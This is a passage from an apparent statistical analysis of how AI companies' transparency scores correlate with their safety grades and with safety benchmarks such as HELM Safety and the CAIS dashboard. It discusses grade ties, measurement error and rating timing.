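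The last column seems to contradict the low correlation of 0.32 outside the top three, partly because it leaves out Meta. For the remaining five companies, the current-harms grade itself gives a correlation of 0.46. The benchmarks give a higher one because xAI does much better on them than its F grade would suggest.

These five companies also have only two grades for information sharing, with a D for Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI and a D- for DeepSeek and Mistral. The correlation therefore shows little more than whether DeepSeek and Mistral do worst on the benchmark. They take the last two places on both HELM Safety and the CAIS dashboard, so the correlation is 0.87 for each, the highest value possible with these ties. Random ordering would put them in the last two places on a given benchmark one time in ten.

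Changing just one grade, xAI's for information sharing, to a D- would lower the figure from 0.87 to 0.58 on HELM Safety and to 0.29 on the CAIS dashboard. Outside the top three, there is too little evidence to show whether openness goes with safer models.

### Why the true agreement could be stronger

Random error in a rating usually pulls its correlation with other ratings toward zero. Suppose a rating of openness and a rating of care would each correlate at 0.8 with a repeat of itself. Even if openness and care were perfectly correlated, the two ratings would correlate at only about 0.8.

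The safety grades changed a good deal between editions. The winter and summer rankings correlate at 0.79 for the eight companies in both, although the institute kept all 35 of its earlier indicators and most of its experts. The transparency ranking agrees with the summer grades just as well, over a slightly different set of eight companies. Some of the movement between editions was real change, so this comparison cannot show exactly how much was error.

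The correlation can also weaken if a company changes between the dates of the ratings. Stanford scored Meta on Llama 4, while the experts had evidence up to June 2026 and could read a safety report on its later model, Muse Spark. Meta might well have a higher transparency score today.

Small differences in score can also have large effects on rank. If Meta had scored two more transparency points, it would have ranked ahead of DeepSeek, and the correlation with the summer grades would have been 0.86 instead of 0.79. Z.ai and Alibaba differ by only 0.01 in the safety grades.

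The benchmarks are imperfect measures too. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench agree only moderately with each other, so a transparency score could hardly agree closely with both. The benchmarks also test only models, so the weak correlations in the first column do not rule out a stronger link between openness and the parts of safety work that outsiders cannot yet test.
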